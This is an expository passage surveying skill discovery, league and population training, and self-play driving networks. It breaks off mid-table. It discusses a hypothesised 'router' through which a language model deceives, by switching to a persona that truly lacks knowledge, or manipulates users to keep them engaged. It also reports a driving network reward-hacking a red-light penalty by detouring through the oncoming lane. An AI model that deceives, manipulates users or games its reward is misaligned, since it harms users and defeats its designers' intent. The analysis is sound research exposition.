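Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, an influential method for learning skills without any task. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill code at random, and the agent keeps it until the end. A second network, the observer, sees each state the agent visits and guesses the code. The agent's reward is

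$$r_z(s) = \ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the observer gives to the true code and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing it. The observer learns to guess better, and the agent learns to visit states that make the guess easy.

Suppose there are two skills, each with probability 0.5. If the observer is 90% sure of the right one, the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$. If it gives each skill 50%, the reward is zero, and if it gives the right skill only 10%, the reward is −1.61. The reward cannot exceed $\ln 2 = 0.69$ per step. On average, it is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states, which measures how much a state reveals about the skill.

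Suppose the corridor no longer contains the charger and the battery pack. Every episode starts on square 3, so that square doesn't distinguish the two codes, and the robot earns more by heading for one end under the first code and the other end under the second. It would learn both drivers' habits without points or recordings.

DIAYN produced a wide range of movements on simulated robots. HalfCheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many different curves, though never in a straight line. Some skills solved standard benchmark tasks, even though the agent had never received the rewards for those tasks.

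An earlier method also learned how often to draw each skill. It drew the more distinctive skills more often, so only those improved, and it soon used just a few. DIAYN avoids this by drawing every skill with equal probability.

The observer can also identify a skill from someone else's behaviour. Given the states in an expert's recording, it picks

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \prod_t q(z \mid s_t)$$

If it gives one of two skills a probability of 0.9 in each of two states, the products are 0.81 for that skill and 0.01 for the other. When the skills are equally likely beforehand, this calculation has the same form as the persona account's Bayesian update, with visited states as the evidence. On HalfCheetah, the method found skills that imitated an expert standing upright, flipping and falling on its face. It failed to imitate a handstand, presumably because no skill came close to one.

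Skills can be easy to tell apart without differing in any way that matters. A robot that crouches at 50 slightly different heights would earn nearly the full reward. DIAYN counters this with a bonus for random actions, since a skill that moves about randomly needs a region of its own to remain recognisable. METRA, which Seohong Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the guessing game with a measure of distance. It learns a map $\phi$ that places consecutive states at most one unit apart, and rewards the agent for moving across that map in the direction $z$:

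$$r_z(s, s') = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z$$

The agent now gets little reward for changing the height of its crouch, because the new posture is only a few steps from the old one, but it gets a lot for travelling far.

### The geometry of skills

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) works out which behaviours training on mutual information can find. It represents a policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later time counting less. With three states, every policy is a point in a triangle. The achievable points form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. If the reward depends only on the state, the average reward is a weighted sum of the shares, so some corner is at least as good as every other point. Each corner is also the best policy for some reward.

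The mutual information between skills and states equals the average KL divergence between each skill's state distribution and the average distribution across all skills. Maximising it assigns all the probability to the policies whose distributions are farthest from that average. These distributions are corners of the set of achievable state distributions, so every skill learned this way is optimal for some reward.

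However, the skills do not cover all the corners. All skills in use must be equally far from the average, and barring coincidences, at most $|S|$ policies can satisfy this in an environment with $|S|$ states. With $|A|$ actions, the polytope can have up to $|A|^{|S|}$ corners. For 10 states and 4 actions, there are at most 10 distinct skills and up to 1,048,576 corners. Adding more codes only produces duplicates, and an agent that only picks its best skill will be suboptimal on many tasks.

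The skills do better as a starting point for further learning. Suppose an adversary chooses a reward $r$ after seeing the agent's initial distribution over states, $\rho$. The agent then moves to a new distribution $\rho^*$ and pays both for the reward it still misses and for the distance it moved:

$$\max_{\rho^+} \mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r] + \mathrm{KL}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho)$$

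The average of the skills is the best starting point in the worst case. This comes close to a theorem that learning many behaviours prepares an agent for an unknown task. But the proof assumes that the agent can move directly from one distribution over states to another, whereas real training changes weights, and the effect on behaviour has to be discovered. The proof also assumes that each skill has its own parameters, which fits a library of separate policies better than a single network.

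A newer result concerns an agent that only selects. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, draw a random reward for each state, with an average of zero, and let the agent pick its best skill. If $I$ is the mutual information, the expected reward is at least

$$\frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

or about half of $I$. Take two skills, each of which spends all its time in one of two states. Their mutual information is 0.69, so the bound guarantees about 0.35. With the paper's scaling of the rewards, the true figure is 0.80.

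The bound applies only when the number of states is finite. Ji and colleagues prove that in continuous environments mutual information can grow without limit while the benefit of choosing among the skills shrinks towards zero. For example, a thousand skills might each stop at a different spot within the same millimetre. A precise enough observer could tell them apart perfectly, but any reward that varies smoothly with position would be almost the same for all of them. Even with finitely many states, the skills may control things that are irrelevant to the rewards that later matter. The number of skills an observer can distinguish is therefore a poor measure of repertoire size.

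### Searching a behavioural foundation model

A behavioural foundation model has a continuum of codes, and users normally look for the single best one for a task. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, searched for many good ones at once. Quality-diversity search sorts behaviours into a grid, for example by how a walking robot's feet touch the ground, and keeps the best behaviour found for each cell. The usual approach randomly changes a network's weights, which numbered about 20,000 here. Bendib and colleagues froze the pretrained model and changed only its 50-number code.

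Each search's score is the sum of the performance in all its filled cells, rescaled. In Walker, a two-legged robot receives rewards throughout the episode. In Cube, a robot arm must handle a cube and rarely receives a reward.

| What the search changes | Walker | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Network weights | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Network weights, after pretraining on the same data | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| A learned compression of the weights | 0.74 | 0.09 |
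| The code of a behavioural foundation model | 0.98 | 0.58 |

The pretrained model barely helps on the easy task but helps a lot on the hard one. Neither pretraining nor a small search space alone explains the gain, since the second and third searches each had only one of the two. Even without search, 10,000 random codes filled more of the grid than 10,000 random networks did. They also did better than random codes in an untrained copy of the model, so the variety came from pretraining.

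In one version of the search, mixing two codes also raised the score on eight of the ten maze and cube tasks, while mixing the weights of two networks brought no consistent gain. This is firmer evidence than BFM-Zero's chosen examples that codes between known ones can produce usable behaviour, although a useful mixture need not behave like a blend of the two originals.

The breadth of the repertoire depends on the data. In a maze, scores fell steadily as Bendib and colleagues replaced recordings of random exploration with recordings of an expert, because the expert takes only a few good routes. The frozen model also limits the repertoire, since no code can produce behaviour the model never learned.

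### Controllers and routers

A controller $\mu(z \mid s)$ chooses which skill to run in each situation. In 2018, Eysenbach and colleagues trained one to pick a skill every 10 steps so that HalfCheetah could jump hurdles. Another picked a skill every 100 steps to move the four-legged robot through five waypoints in order, with a reward only at each waypoint. Both learned faster than several standard methods that choose every action separately.

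The behaviour of the whole system is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_z \mu(z \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s, z)$$

This is the mixture of modes from the five conditions, except that the weights depend on the situation. If an engineer freezes the skills and trains only the controller, the reweighting condition holds exactly, but only because the engineer built the system that way.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah consider whether post-training could give a language model a similar mechanism, which they call a router. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to keep users engaged. The network might learn to estimate the probability that the user is getting bored and to switch to another persona when the estimate gets too high. The system as a whole would then act to keep the user talking, even though none of the personas wants to.

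A router could also deceive without a dishonest persona. In another of their examples, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. The developer trains the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who really doesn't know the answer, whenever the subject comes up.

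On the router view, the personas are sophisticated and the rule for switching between them is simple, so the rule's aim should be fairly predictable from the training, and the rule may fail in unfamiliar situations. Robots with learned skills usually reverse this division, with simpler skills and a more sophisticated controller. A controller that selects among walking skills is often the only part of the robot that has trained on the task, so it should be the more capable planner.

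### Where the goal resides

Suppose a toy robot can dance, play music and hide. A safety inspector tests each skill and finds it harmless. The controller earns a point for every minute that a child keeps playing. It learns to start a new skill whenever the child turns towards the bedroom, so the child is still up at midnight.

If the controller is replaced with one that picks skills at random, the same three skills no longer keep the child up, so the goal is not in the skills. If the dance is disabled and the original controller plays music at the moments when it would have danced, its behaviour is organised around the child's attention. If it does nothing at those moments, it was following a routine that happened to keep the child up. Either way, the harm comes from which skill the controller chooses in each situation, which an inspector cannot see by testing skills one at a time. The skills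 and the controller are harder to separate if the task reward also trains the skills, because the dance itself may then become harder for the child to walk away from.

The controller also links otherwise unrelated behaviours. Anyone who has seen the robot hide at bedtime has reason to expect music the next time the child turns away. The controller is more like a persona than any of its skills is, because one aim shows up in several behaviours. But one controller amounts to only one character. A repertoire of characters would require a network that contains several controllers, or a controller that takes its goal as an input.

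### Distinguishable skills and correlated traits

A network trained with skill codes has a repertoire and a conditioning signal by design. But without a controller, nothing in the training makes its traits go together.

Suppose the observer sees only whether a vase is broken and whether the carpet is dirty. Four skills are perfectly distinguishable only if each leaves a different combination: a broken vase, a dirty carpet, both or neither. The covariance between the two kinds of damage is then zero, so by the covariance rule, evidence that the agent breaks vases would not raise its expected chance of dirtying the carpet.

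With two skills, the training objective gives the full score of 0.69 to a pair in which one skill is careful and the other careless, and also to a pair in which one breaks the vase but spares the carpet and the other does the reverse. Whether the traits correlate, and in which direction, therefore depends on the physics of the room or on accidents of training. Klissarov and colleagues note more generally that inferring the code from behaviour enforces only that the skills are separable.

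### Separate modules and shared weights

Many skill libraries consist of separate networks or programs. Quality-diversity search normally stores one network per cell, and the networks can be inconsistent. In *The Quality-Diversity Transformer*, Macé, Pierrot and colleagues (2023) took three representative policies for walking a four-legged robot to a chosen spot and ran each 30 times from slightly different starting positions. Runs of the same policy ended in widely scattered places. Macé and colleagues attribute this to the usual practice of judging a policy on a single episode, which favours lucky runs.

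"The Quality-Diversity Transformer" changed the search to prefer policies that behave the same way each time, then trained a single network on recordings of those policies. The network works like a decision transformer, but the user requests a behaviour, such as a final position, instead of a return. It reached its targets more accurately than the library of policies it had learned from, and to some extent reached targets that were not in the training data.

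Moving skills from a library into one network also changes what fine-tuning can do. A library keeps its skills separate, like a chess program and a floor sweeper connected by a switch, so retraining one skill cannot cause a broad shift unless the controller also changes. In a single network, the skills share weights, so training one can affect the others, though it may only damage them rather than move the agent towards a related mode.

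DIAYN's fine-tuning experiment leaves this open. Eysenbach and colleagues took the skill that already scored highest on a task and continued training it with the task reward. On three simulated robots, this was faster than starting from random weights. Selection clearly helped, but the researchers selected the skill themselves, by trying every skill beforehand. They also measured only the reward on the new task, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to the other skills.

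## League and population training

Competitive games give an agent another reason to learn several behaviours, because an agent that always plays the same way loses to anyone who works out how to beat it. Developers therefore train these agents against varied opponents, usually other agents or earlier versions of the same agent.

### Why self-play can go in circles

In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself. This works well if strategies can be ranked, so that beating the current version means being better overall. Zhang, Xu and colleagues call such games transitive in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a non-transitive game.

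Suppose an agent trains against a copy of itself and mostly plays rock. The copy does too, so reward training moves the agent towards paper. Once both play paper, scissors wins, and once both play scissors, rock wins. Each step improves the agent's play against its current opponent, but after three steps it is back where it started. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) trained a small network this way in *NeuPL*. It cycled through the three strategies indefinitely but kept only one at a time, much as the corridor robot lost its second habit.

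Fictitious self-play trains the agent against an even mixture of all its past versions. In rock-paper-scissors, if the past versions are one rock player and one paper player, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, then paper averages 0.5, scissors 0 and rock −0.5. The agent therefore keeps playing paper until enough paper players have joined the mixture to make scissors the better answer. Over time, the swings in the mixture's proportions shrink, and it approaches one-third of each move. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

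Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) trains each new policy against the equilibrium of the policies so far. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first policy plays rock, PSRO adds one that plays paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so the next addition plays scissors. The equilibrium of all three is to play each equally often. Nothing beats that mixture, so the process stops with three separate policies.

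### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that its units counter one another somewhat like rock, paper and scissors, and that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents. The company's program, AlphaStar, learned in a league, a population of agents that train against one another. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe its members:

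- Main agents try to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players. The other 15% are against past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters.
- Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents.
- League exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league.
- Past players are frozen copies of all three types, which no longer learn.

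A copy of an exploiter joins the league once the exploiter beats its targets in more than 70% of games or reaches its time limit. A main exploiter then resets to its starting weights, while a league exploiter has a 25% chance of doing so. Exploiters don't have to be good all-round players, and DeepMind compares them to a friend who practises one strategy to expose another player's flaws.

The league also has to decide which past players an agent should meet. If $x$ is the agent's win rate against an opponent, the default weight of that opponent is

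$$f(x) = (1 - x)^p$$

and dividing by the sum of the weights gives its share of the games. Take three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With $p = 2$ the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so the shares are about 1%, 23% and 76%. An even mixture would spend a third of the games on an opponent the agent nearly always beats. It would also let the agent ignore a rare strategy that defeats it, since one bad matchup among hundreds barely affects the average. Exploiters and struggling main agents sometimes use the weight $x(1-x)$ instead. In the example this gives shares of 21%, 58% and 21%, and so favours opponents of similar strength.

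Twelve agents trained for 44 days, and by the end the league held almost 900 players. On the game's official server, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top tier, with all three of the game's races, and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. In smaller experiments, main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

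Another of these experiments measured whether agents forgot how to beat their past versions. Self-play alone scored 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and weighted past opponents. But its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that kept playing past opponents.

Most of the league's variety was in the exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues counted the league's rock-paper-scissors cycles, defined as sets of three players in which each beats the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million cycles involved an exploiter, and about 200 involved only main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones. People who played AlphaStar online faced main agents, the least cyclic part of the league.

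### Human replays and build orders

AlphaStar's networks first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. One input, $z$, summarised the human player's strategy. It contained the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and a record of what the player had during the game. In 10% of the imitation training $z$ was set to zero, so the networks also learned to play without it.

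The later reward training kept the human strategies alive in two ways. A KL penalty discouraged the agents from moving away from the imitating network, and main agents often earned extra reward for following a $z$ drawn at random from the human games. Vinyals and colleagues measured what each part contributed:

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reward training | 1,020 |
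| The same with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same with human build orders | 1,540 |

For example, an agent that fights well with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of correct actions it needs to use aircraft well.

The input $z$ is a conditioning signal, and DeepMind writes that one network per race came to represent many strategies. This is the closest AlphaStar gets to a repertoire in one set of weights, but the repertoire came from people, so it is weak evidence about agents trained from scratch. In the public games, AlphaStar was not given a particular opening and chose its own.

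### Many networks or one

A league of 900 players is a repertoire only in a loose sense, because each player has its own weights. Deploying one main agent leaves out the others, and no prompt or fine-tuning can retrieve a strategy stored in another player's weights. The preliminary AlphaStar that played professionals in December 2018 kept more of the league's variety. DeepMind (2019) describes it as a Nash distribution over several league agents. Selection among strategies therefore happened outside the networks, as it would with a switch between a chess program and a floor sweeper.

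Separate networks are not always varied either, because nothing in self-play pushes them to differ from each other. *PopGen* (2026) trained self-play agents on a task in which two partners must meet at one of four landmarks. Each agent committed to a single landmark, and a population of four covered 2.8 landmarks on average, close to the 2.7 expected if each agent chose independently at random. In one run, all four chose the west landmark.

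League training can also add variety within each network. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues gave the exploiters goals as inputs and report that these exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

### Neural Population Learning

Neural Population Learning (NeuPL) puts the whole population in one network. The network receives the game so far and a vector $\sigma_i$, which lists the probability of meeting each member of the population. Strategy $i$ is the network's behavior when it receives $\sigma_i$, and training makes it the best response to that mixture of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors with four strategies, the vectors might end up as follows.

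| Strategy | Vector | Opponents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | None, fixed in advance | Rock |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Strategy 1 | Paper |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | Strategy 2 | Scissors |
| 4 | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) | An even mixture of 1, 2 and 3 | Anything, since nothing beats the mixture |

Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a vector $\sigma_i$, and draw an opponent $j$ with the probabilities it lists.
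2. Let the network play both sides, with $\sigma_i$ on one side and $\sigma_j$ on the other, and train strategy $i$ to earn more.
3. From time to time, estimate how each strategy fares against each other one, compute the equilibria and update the vectors.

In symbols, strategy $i$ maximises

$$J_i = \sum_j \sigma_{ij}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid \pi(\cdot \mid o, \sigma_i) \text{ plays } \pi(\cdot \mid o', \sigma_j)\,\right]$$

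where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the probability of meeting $j$, $G$ is the return, and $o$ and $o'$ are what the two players have seen. Strategies with the same vector are the same strategy, so the number of distinct ones can grow during training. The vector enters only in the last part of the network, which chooses the action. All strategies share the earlier parts, which process what the agent sees and remember what has happened.

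Liu and colleagues tested this in running-with-scissors, a game where two players walk around collecting rocks, papers and scissors. Each sees only a 4-by-4 patch of the map and has to guess what the other is collecting. The first three strategies each specialised in one item. The fourth watched its opponent before choosing a counter, and so beat any mixture of the first three. The fifth learned to deceive the fourth. The number of distinct strategies levelled off at about 12, however large a population the researchers allowed.

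A NeuPL population of eight beat populations of eight separate networks trained with PSRO, even when those had twice as many training updates. Sharing weights seems to explain much of this. Liu and colleagues trained new agents against mixtures of a trained network's strategies, starting some with that network's perception and memory layers and others with random weights. The agents with random weights slowly learned to beat the mixture of the first two strategies. They failed against mixtures of the first four or seven despite long training, while the agents with transferred layers succeeded.

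The method doesn't create variety when the game allows little. In simulated two-against-two football, it produced a short series of strategies, each trained mostly against the one before, which is close to ordinary self-play.

The original network learns responses only to the mixtures on its list. Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, also trained it on random mixtures. In a bidding game with five cards, a network that received the true mixture did almost as well as an exact best response. A network trained without the random mixtures did not generalise well to new ones. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) also conditions its network on the mixture, and compares its method with NeuPL.

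Unlike a goal or a skill code, NeuPL's signal describes the agent's opponents, and the agent's behaviour follows from that description. For example, to make the agent play paper, a user has to give it a signal describing opponents that play rock.

### Must an agent predict its opponents?

One might argue that any agent trained against many opponents has a repertoire that includes their strategies, even without a signal like NeuPL's. The argument would be that the agent must predict its opponents to play well, and that whatever can predict a strategy can also carry it out. If this were right, a single AlphaStar main agent might still hold the strategies of hundreds of past players, including the exploiters.

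The first premise has fairly good support. The agent in the simplex version of NeuPL was trained only to win, but its memory carries information about the opponent. Liu, Lanctot and colleagues trained a small extra network to identify the opponent from that memory, without letting this training affect the agent. The network's estimates closely followed the exact Bayesian calculation as the game went on.

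*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) reports a similar result in a cooperative cooking game. An agent with memory trained with partners who prepared ingredients and served soup at different speeds, and it could tell each partner which job to do. As each episode went on, a simple probe of the agent's network activity could identify new partners' speeds increasingly well. In another version, the agent could see only its own square and trained with partners of varying skill. It still served 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory.

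However, when the agent could not assign the jobs, its memory held much less about the partner's speeds, even less than the memory of an agent trained with only one partner. Agents therefore learn about others when the knowledge changes what they should do, and that knowledge may be quite narrow, since knowing a partner's speeds falls far short of knowing its policy. *IRumAI* (2026) found similarly narrow knowledge in a rummy-playing network. Its probe identified 9.9 percentage points more of the cards most likely to be in the opponent's hand than card counting did, but this is information about the opponent's hidden cards, not about how the opponent plays them.

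Some good strategies don't require predicting the opponent. An agent that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. The premise is therefore true only when the opponent's past behaviour helps the agent choose its next action.

### From predicting a strategy to playing it

The second premise is weaker, because a network can learn to recognise a policy without being able to carry it out. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learned to recognise players from observations of small poker games. In Leduc poker, it picked the right policy out of 500 candidates 57.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. But its output is a vector that identifies the player, and the method offers no direct way to turn that vector back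 into a policy. An older design that also learns to imitate the player's actions was less accurate, at 38.9%.

Standard agents often keep prediction and action separate. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common setup where one network summarises the history, a second uses the summary to predict the other player's actions, and the policy receives the summary as extra input. In *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), predicting the other player is a side task that improves the features the agent uses for its own best response. In both cases, the agent predicts the opponent's actions but never carries them out. An engineer could use the predictor to control the agent, but in a game like poker the predictor would also have to treat the opponent's private cards as its own.

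The premise does hold if the designer builds it in. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same weights to choose an agent's actions and to model the other player. To choose an action, the network takes as input its own goal and its estimate of the other player's goal. To model the other player, it swaps the two goals and takes the game state from that player's position. The network can therefore produce any behavior it can predict in its opponent. NeuPL has the same property for a simpler reason. Its opponents are the same network with different vectors, so it would contain their strategies even if it never predicted anything.

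In the simplex experiments, when the network met opponents from a separately trained population, the identities that an extra network read from its memory shifted towards its own most similar strategies. This shows that the memory tracks similarity. It doesn't show that the agent understands strangers by running its own strategy to predict theirs, because the extra network could only classify opponents as members of the agent's own population.

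*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to the persona account. Agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each episode lasted 100 rounds. Half of the episodes were against another learning agent and half against a simple random player. Such a player is defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

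In one of their two methods, the agent begins as a sequence model trained to predict games between these random players. It then acts according to

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a \mid x)\, e^{\beta Q(x, a)}$$

where $x$ is the history, $p$ is the model's prediction, $Q$ estimates the return of action $a$, and $\beta$ sets how much the return matters. This has the same form as the KL-regularised solution, applied to one action at a time. At the outset, $p$ is a mixture over many players, and the history narrows down which one is acting, so the model can enact what it predicts. A language model gets its personas in much the same way, since continuing a character's speech and predicting it are the same operation.

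The method then retrains the model on the games it has just played, which could gradually erase the original players. Weis and colleagues tested whether the agents came to cooperate, not whether the original players remain available. Their results do support the first premise, because having to infer the opponent changed how the agents behaved. Agents trained with the mixed opponents learned to cooperate, but they ended up defecting if they faced only another learning agent or if the researchers told them whom they were playing.

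### Strategies as modes

NeuPL clearly meets the first two conditions, because one set of weights contains about 12 strategies in running-with-scissors and a vector selects among them. AlphaStar's league fails the first, though its individual networks have a repertoire of human openings. The strategies also look reasonably coherent within a game, because each has to work for a whole match against an opponent trying to exploit it. Neither system has faced a situation outside its game.

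Competition provides a source of trait correlation that skill codes lack. Under StarCraft's rules, for example, an early attack usually means fewer workers and a weaker economy later, so the attack is evidence about the rest of the player's game. In the prisoner's dilemma agents, the correlation comes from learning. Their ability to adapt to whoever they meet helps them do well against the random players, but it also lets another agent train to extort them, pushing them to cooperate while it takes the larger share. Weis and colleagues found that two such extorting agents, trained against each other, moved towards cooperation. These correlations are still much narrower than a character, since nothing links an early attack or a willingness to cooperate to conduct outside the game.

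There is less evidence about whether fine-tuning reweights existing strategies. NeuPL's transfer experiment kept the perception and memory layers but gave each new agent a new final part, which chooses among strategies. The experiment therefore shows that the strategies share skills, but it doesn't test reweighting. AlphaStar's exploiters are more suggestive. Each reset returned them to a network that had learned many human strategies, and Vinyals and colleagues note that they could then quickly find a specialist one. This is consistent with selection from a repertoire, but the exploiters went on to train on reward for a long time, and the strategies they started from were human.

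## Self-play drivers with adjustable driving styles

Traffic is also a kind of game, since two cars may want the same gap. Several groups now train driving networks by self-play in simulated traffic, giving each car its own mix of rewards, which the network receives as an input. By changing that input, users can make a single network drive cautiously or aggressively, even though it was trained from scratch without recordings of human drivers. These networks allow an unusually direct test of the analogy with personas, because people readily describe drivers in terms of character and because researchers have fine-tuned such a network under one setting and measured the effects under others.

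### Gigaflow

Most of this work builds on Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple introduced in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Gigaflow simulates 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users on one of eight maps, which the program stretches, skews and mirrors for variety. Every road user starts at a random place and must reach a random destination. A single network with three million weights controls them all, including the trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

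Slightly simplified, the reward at each step is

$$r = r_{\text{goal}} - (w_c + 0.1\,|v|)\,[\text{collision}] - w_r\,[\text{red light}] - w_k\,[\text{harsh movement}] + \dots$$

Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and $v$ is the speed in metres per second. The other terms concern leaving the road, position and direction in the lane, reversing, and lost time. At the start of an episode, the program draws new reward weights for every road user: $w_c$ between 0 and 3, $w_r$ between 0 and 1, $w_k$ between 0 and 0.1, and so on. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, a collision subtracts between 1 and 4 points, while reaching a waypoint adds 1.

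The network receives these weights as inputs, so they serve as $z$ in $\pi(a \mid s, z)$. A car does not see the weights or destinations of the cars around it. It has to cope with neighbours that may or may not stop at a red light and, occasionally, ones that drive against the traffic.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the network, without further training, on three benchmarks against programs built specifically for each one. The network scored 93.8 on nuPlan, where the previous best was 92.2, and 99.2 on Waymax, where the previous best was at most 94.3. On the longest routes in the CARLA simulator, it scored 92 against 83. In Gigaflow's own traffic, with every car on a careful setting, a car averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

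The driving also looks fairly human. The network scored 0.62 on a measure of realism on which replayed recordings of real traffic score 0.72. Several networks that had learned from such recordings scored lower. People chose the maps and the reward terms, but nobody showed the network how to drive. Some other researchers do add human examples to self-play. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) do so in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, start from a network that imitated drivers in another city.

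### What the reward weights change

To find out which weights matter most, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random sets of weights and had the network drive the same nuPlan scenes with each set. They grouped the resulting routes by similarity and ranked the weights by how well each predicted a route's group. The preferred position within the lane was the best predictor, followed by how close the car had to get to its goal. The other four in the top six were lane centring, comfort and two weights for alignment with the lane.

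The collision and red-light weights, which seem most like character traits, were not among the six, probably because the scenes last only seconds. A driver that strongly avoids collisions and one that doesn't may follow the same route when no collision threatens. However, lowering the red-light weight does make the network more likely to run red lights.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, rebuilt the method on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with networks about a tenth of the size. They pointed out that random weights don't guarantee varied driving, and checked three of them:

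- The preferred lane position works like a dial. Cars drive close to the offset in their input, except at the far right, where the road edge probably leaves too little room.
- The off-road weight works more like a threshold. Cars with a very low weight leave the road more often, but above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the weight makes no difference.
- The effect of the collision weight depends on both drivers. In 49% of collisions at least one car had a weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs include such a car. Pairs in which both weights were that low made up 1% of all pairs and 8% of collisions.

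The weights therefore change how the cars drive. But each check compares a weight only with the behaviour that weight scores, so the checks don't show whether cars that leave the road more often also collide more when their collision weights are equal.

A style combines many weights. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a network with ten such inputs and named three settings "aggressive", "normal" and "cautious". They tested each setting in 1,000 difficult scenes with other cars that followed a simple rule. The aggressive setting reached its goal most often, but it also collided most and moved most abruptly. The cautious setting reached its goal least often and collided slightly more than the normal one. The researchers suggest that hesitation in dense traffic can provoke dangerous situations. The reward here covers a driver's caution about being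 hit but not its actual safety, so a more cautious driver isn't necessarily safer.

### Driving around a red light

Sisask and colleagues tested their network in CARLA with the weights for collisions, red lights, comfort and lane-keeping set to the highest values used in training. They then watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. About 84% arose because CARLA, unlike the training simulator, penalises a car that has crossed the stop line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

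In the other 16%, the car swung into the oncoming lane, went around the end of the stop line and drove through the red light. In the training simulator, the stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so the detour avoids the red-light penalty. This is reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. Sisask and colleagues believe Gigaflow models lights in much the same way, but it ran very few red lights on the same benchmarks, and they could not explain the difference.

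A high red-light weight teaches the network a large penalty for crossing a particular line, not a general respect for traffic rules. Most people would expect a law-abiding driver to stay out of the oncoming lane as well as stop at red lights, because respect for one rule usually comes with respect for the others. The network's behaviour towards pedestrians is similarly narrow. It gave way to 85% of those already on a crossing, mostly by passing behind them, but stopped for only 39% of those waiting at the roadside. A considerate driver would do both, whereas a driver that only avoids collisions has little reason to stop for someone standing still.

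### A probing mode and a neutral mode

Designers can also give a mode its own purpose. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), half of the cars in each episode drive in a neutral mode and earn the ordinary reward. The other half drive in a probing mode and earn extra reward when they make their three nearest neighbours less certain. A number given to the network sets the mode, with 0 for neutral and any value above 0, up to 0.5, for probing.

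To measure a car's uncertainty $U$, the program runs the network five times with different random parts switched off and compares the outputs. The extra reward at time $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j}\bigl(U_j(t) - U_j(t-1)\bigr)$$

where $j$ runs over the three neighbours. If one neighbour's uncertainty rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the others' stays the same, the probing car earns 0.1. Because only the change counts, a car gains nothing by staying beside a neighbour that is already confused.

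Training alongside the probing mode made the neutral mode better at its task than ordinary self-play did. Marvi and colleagues measured this by the share of cars that reached their goal without a collision.

| Test | Neutral mode | Ordinary self-play |
|---|---|---|
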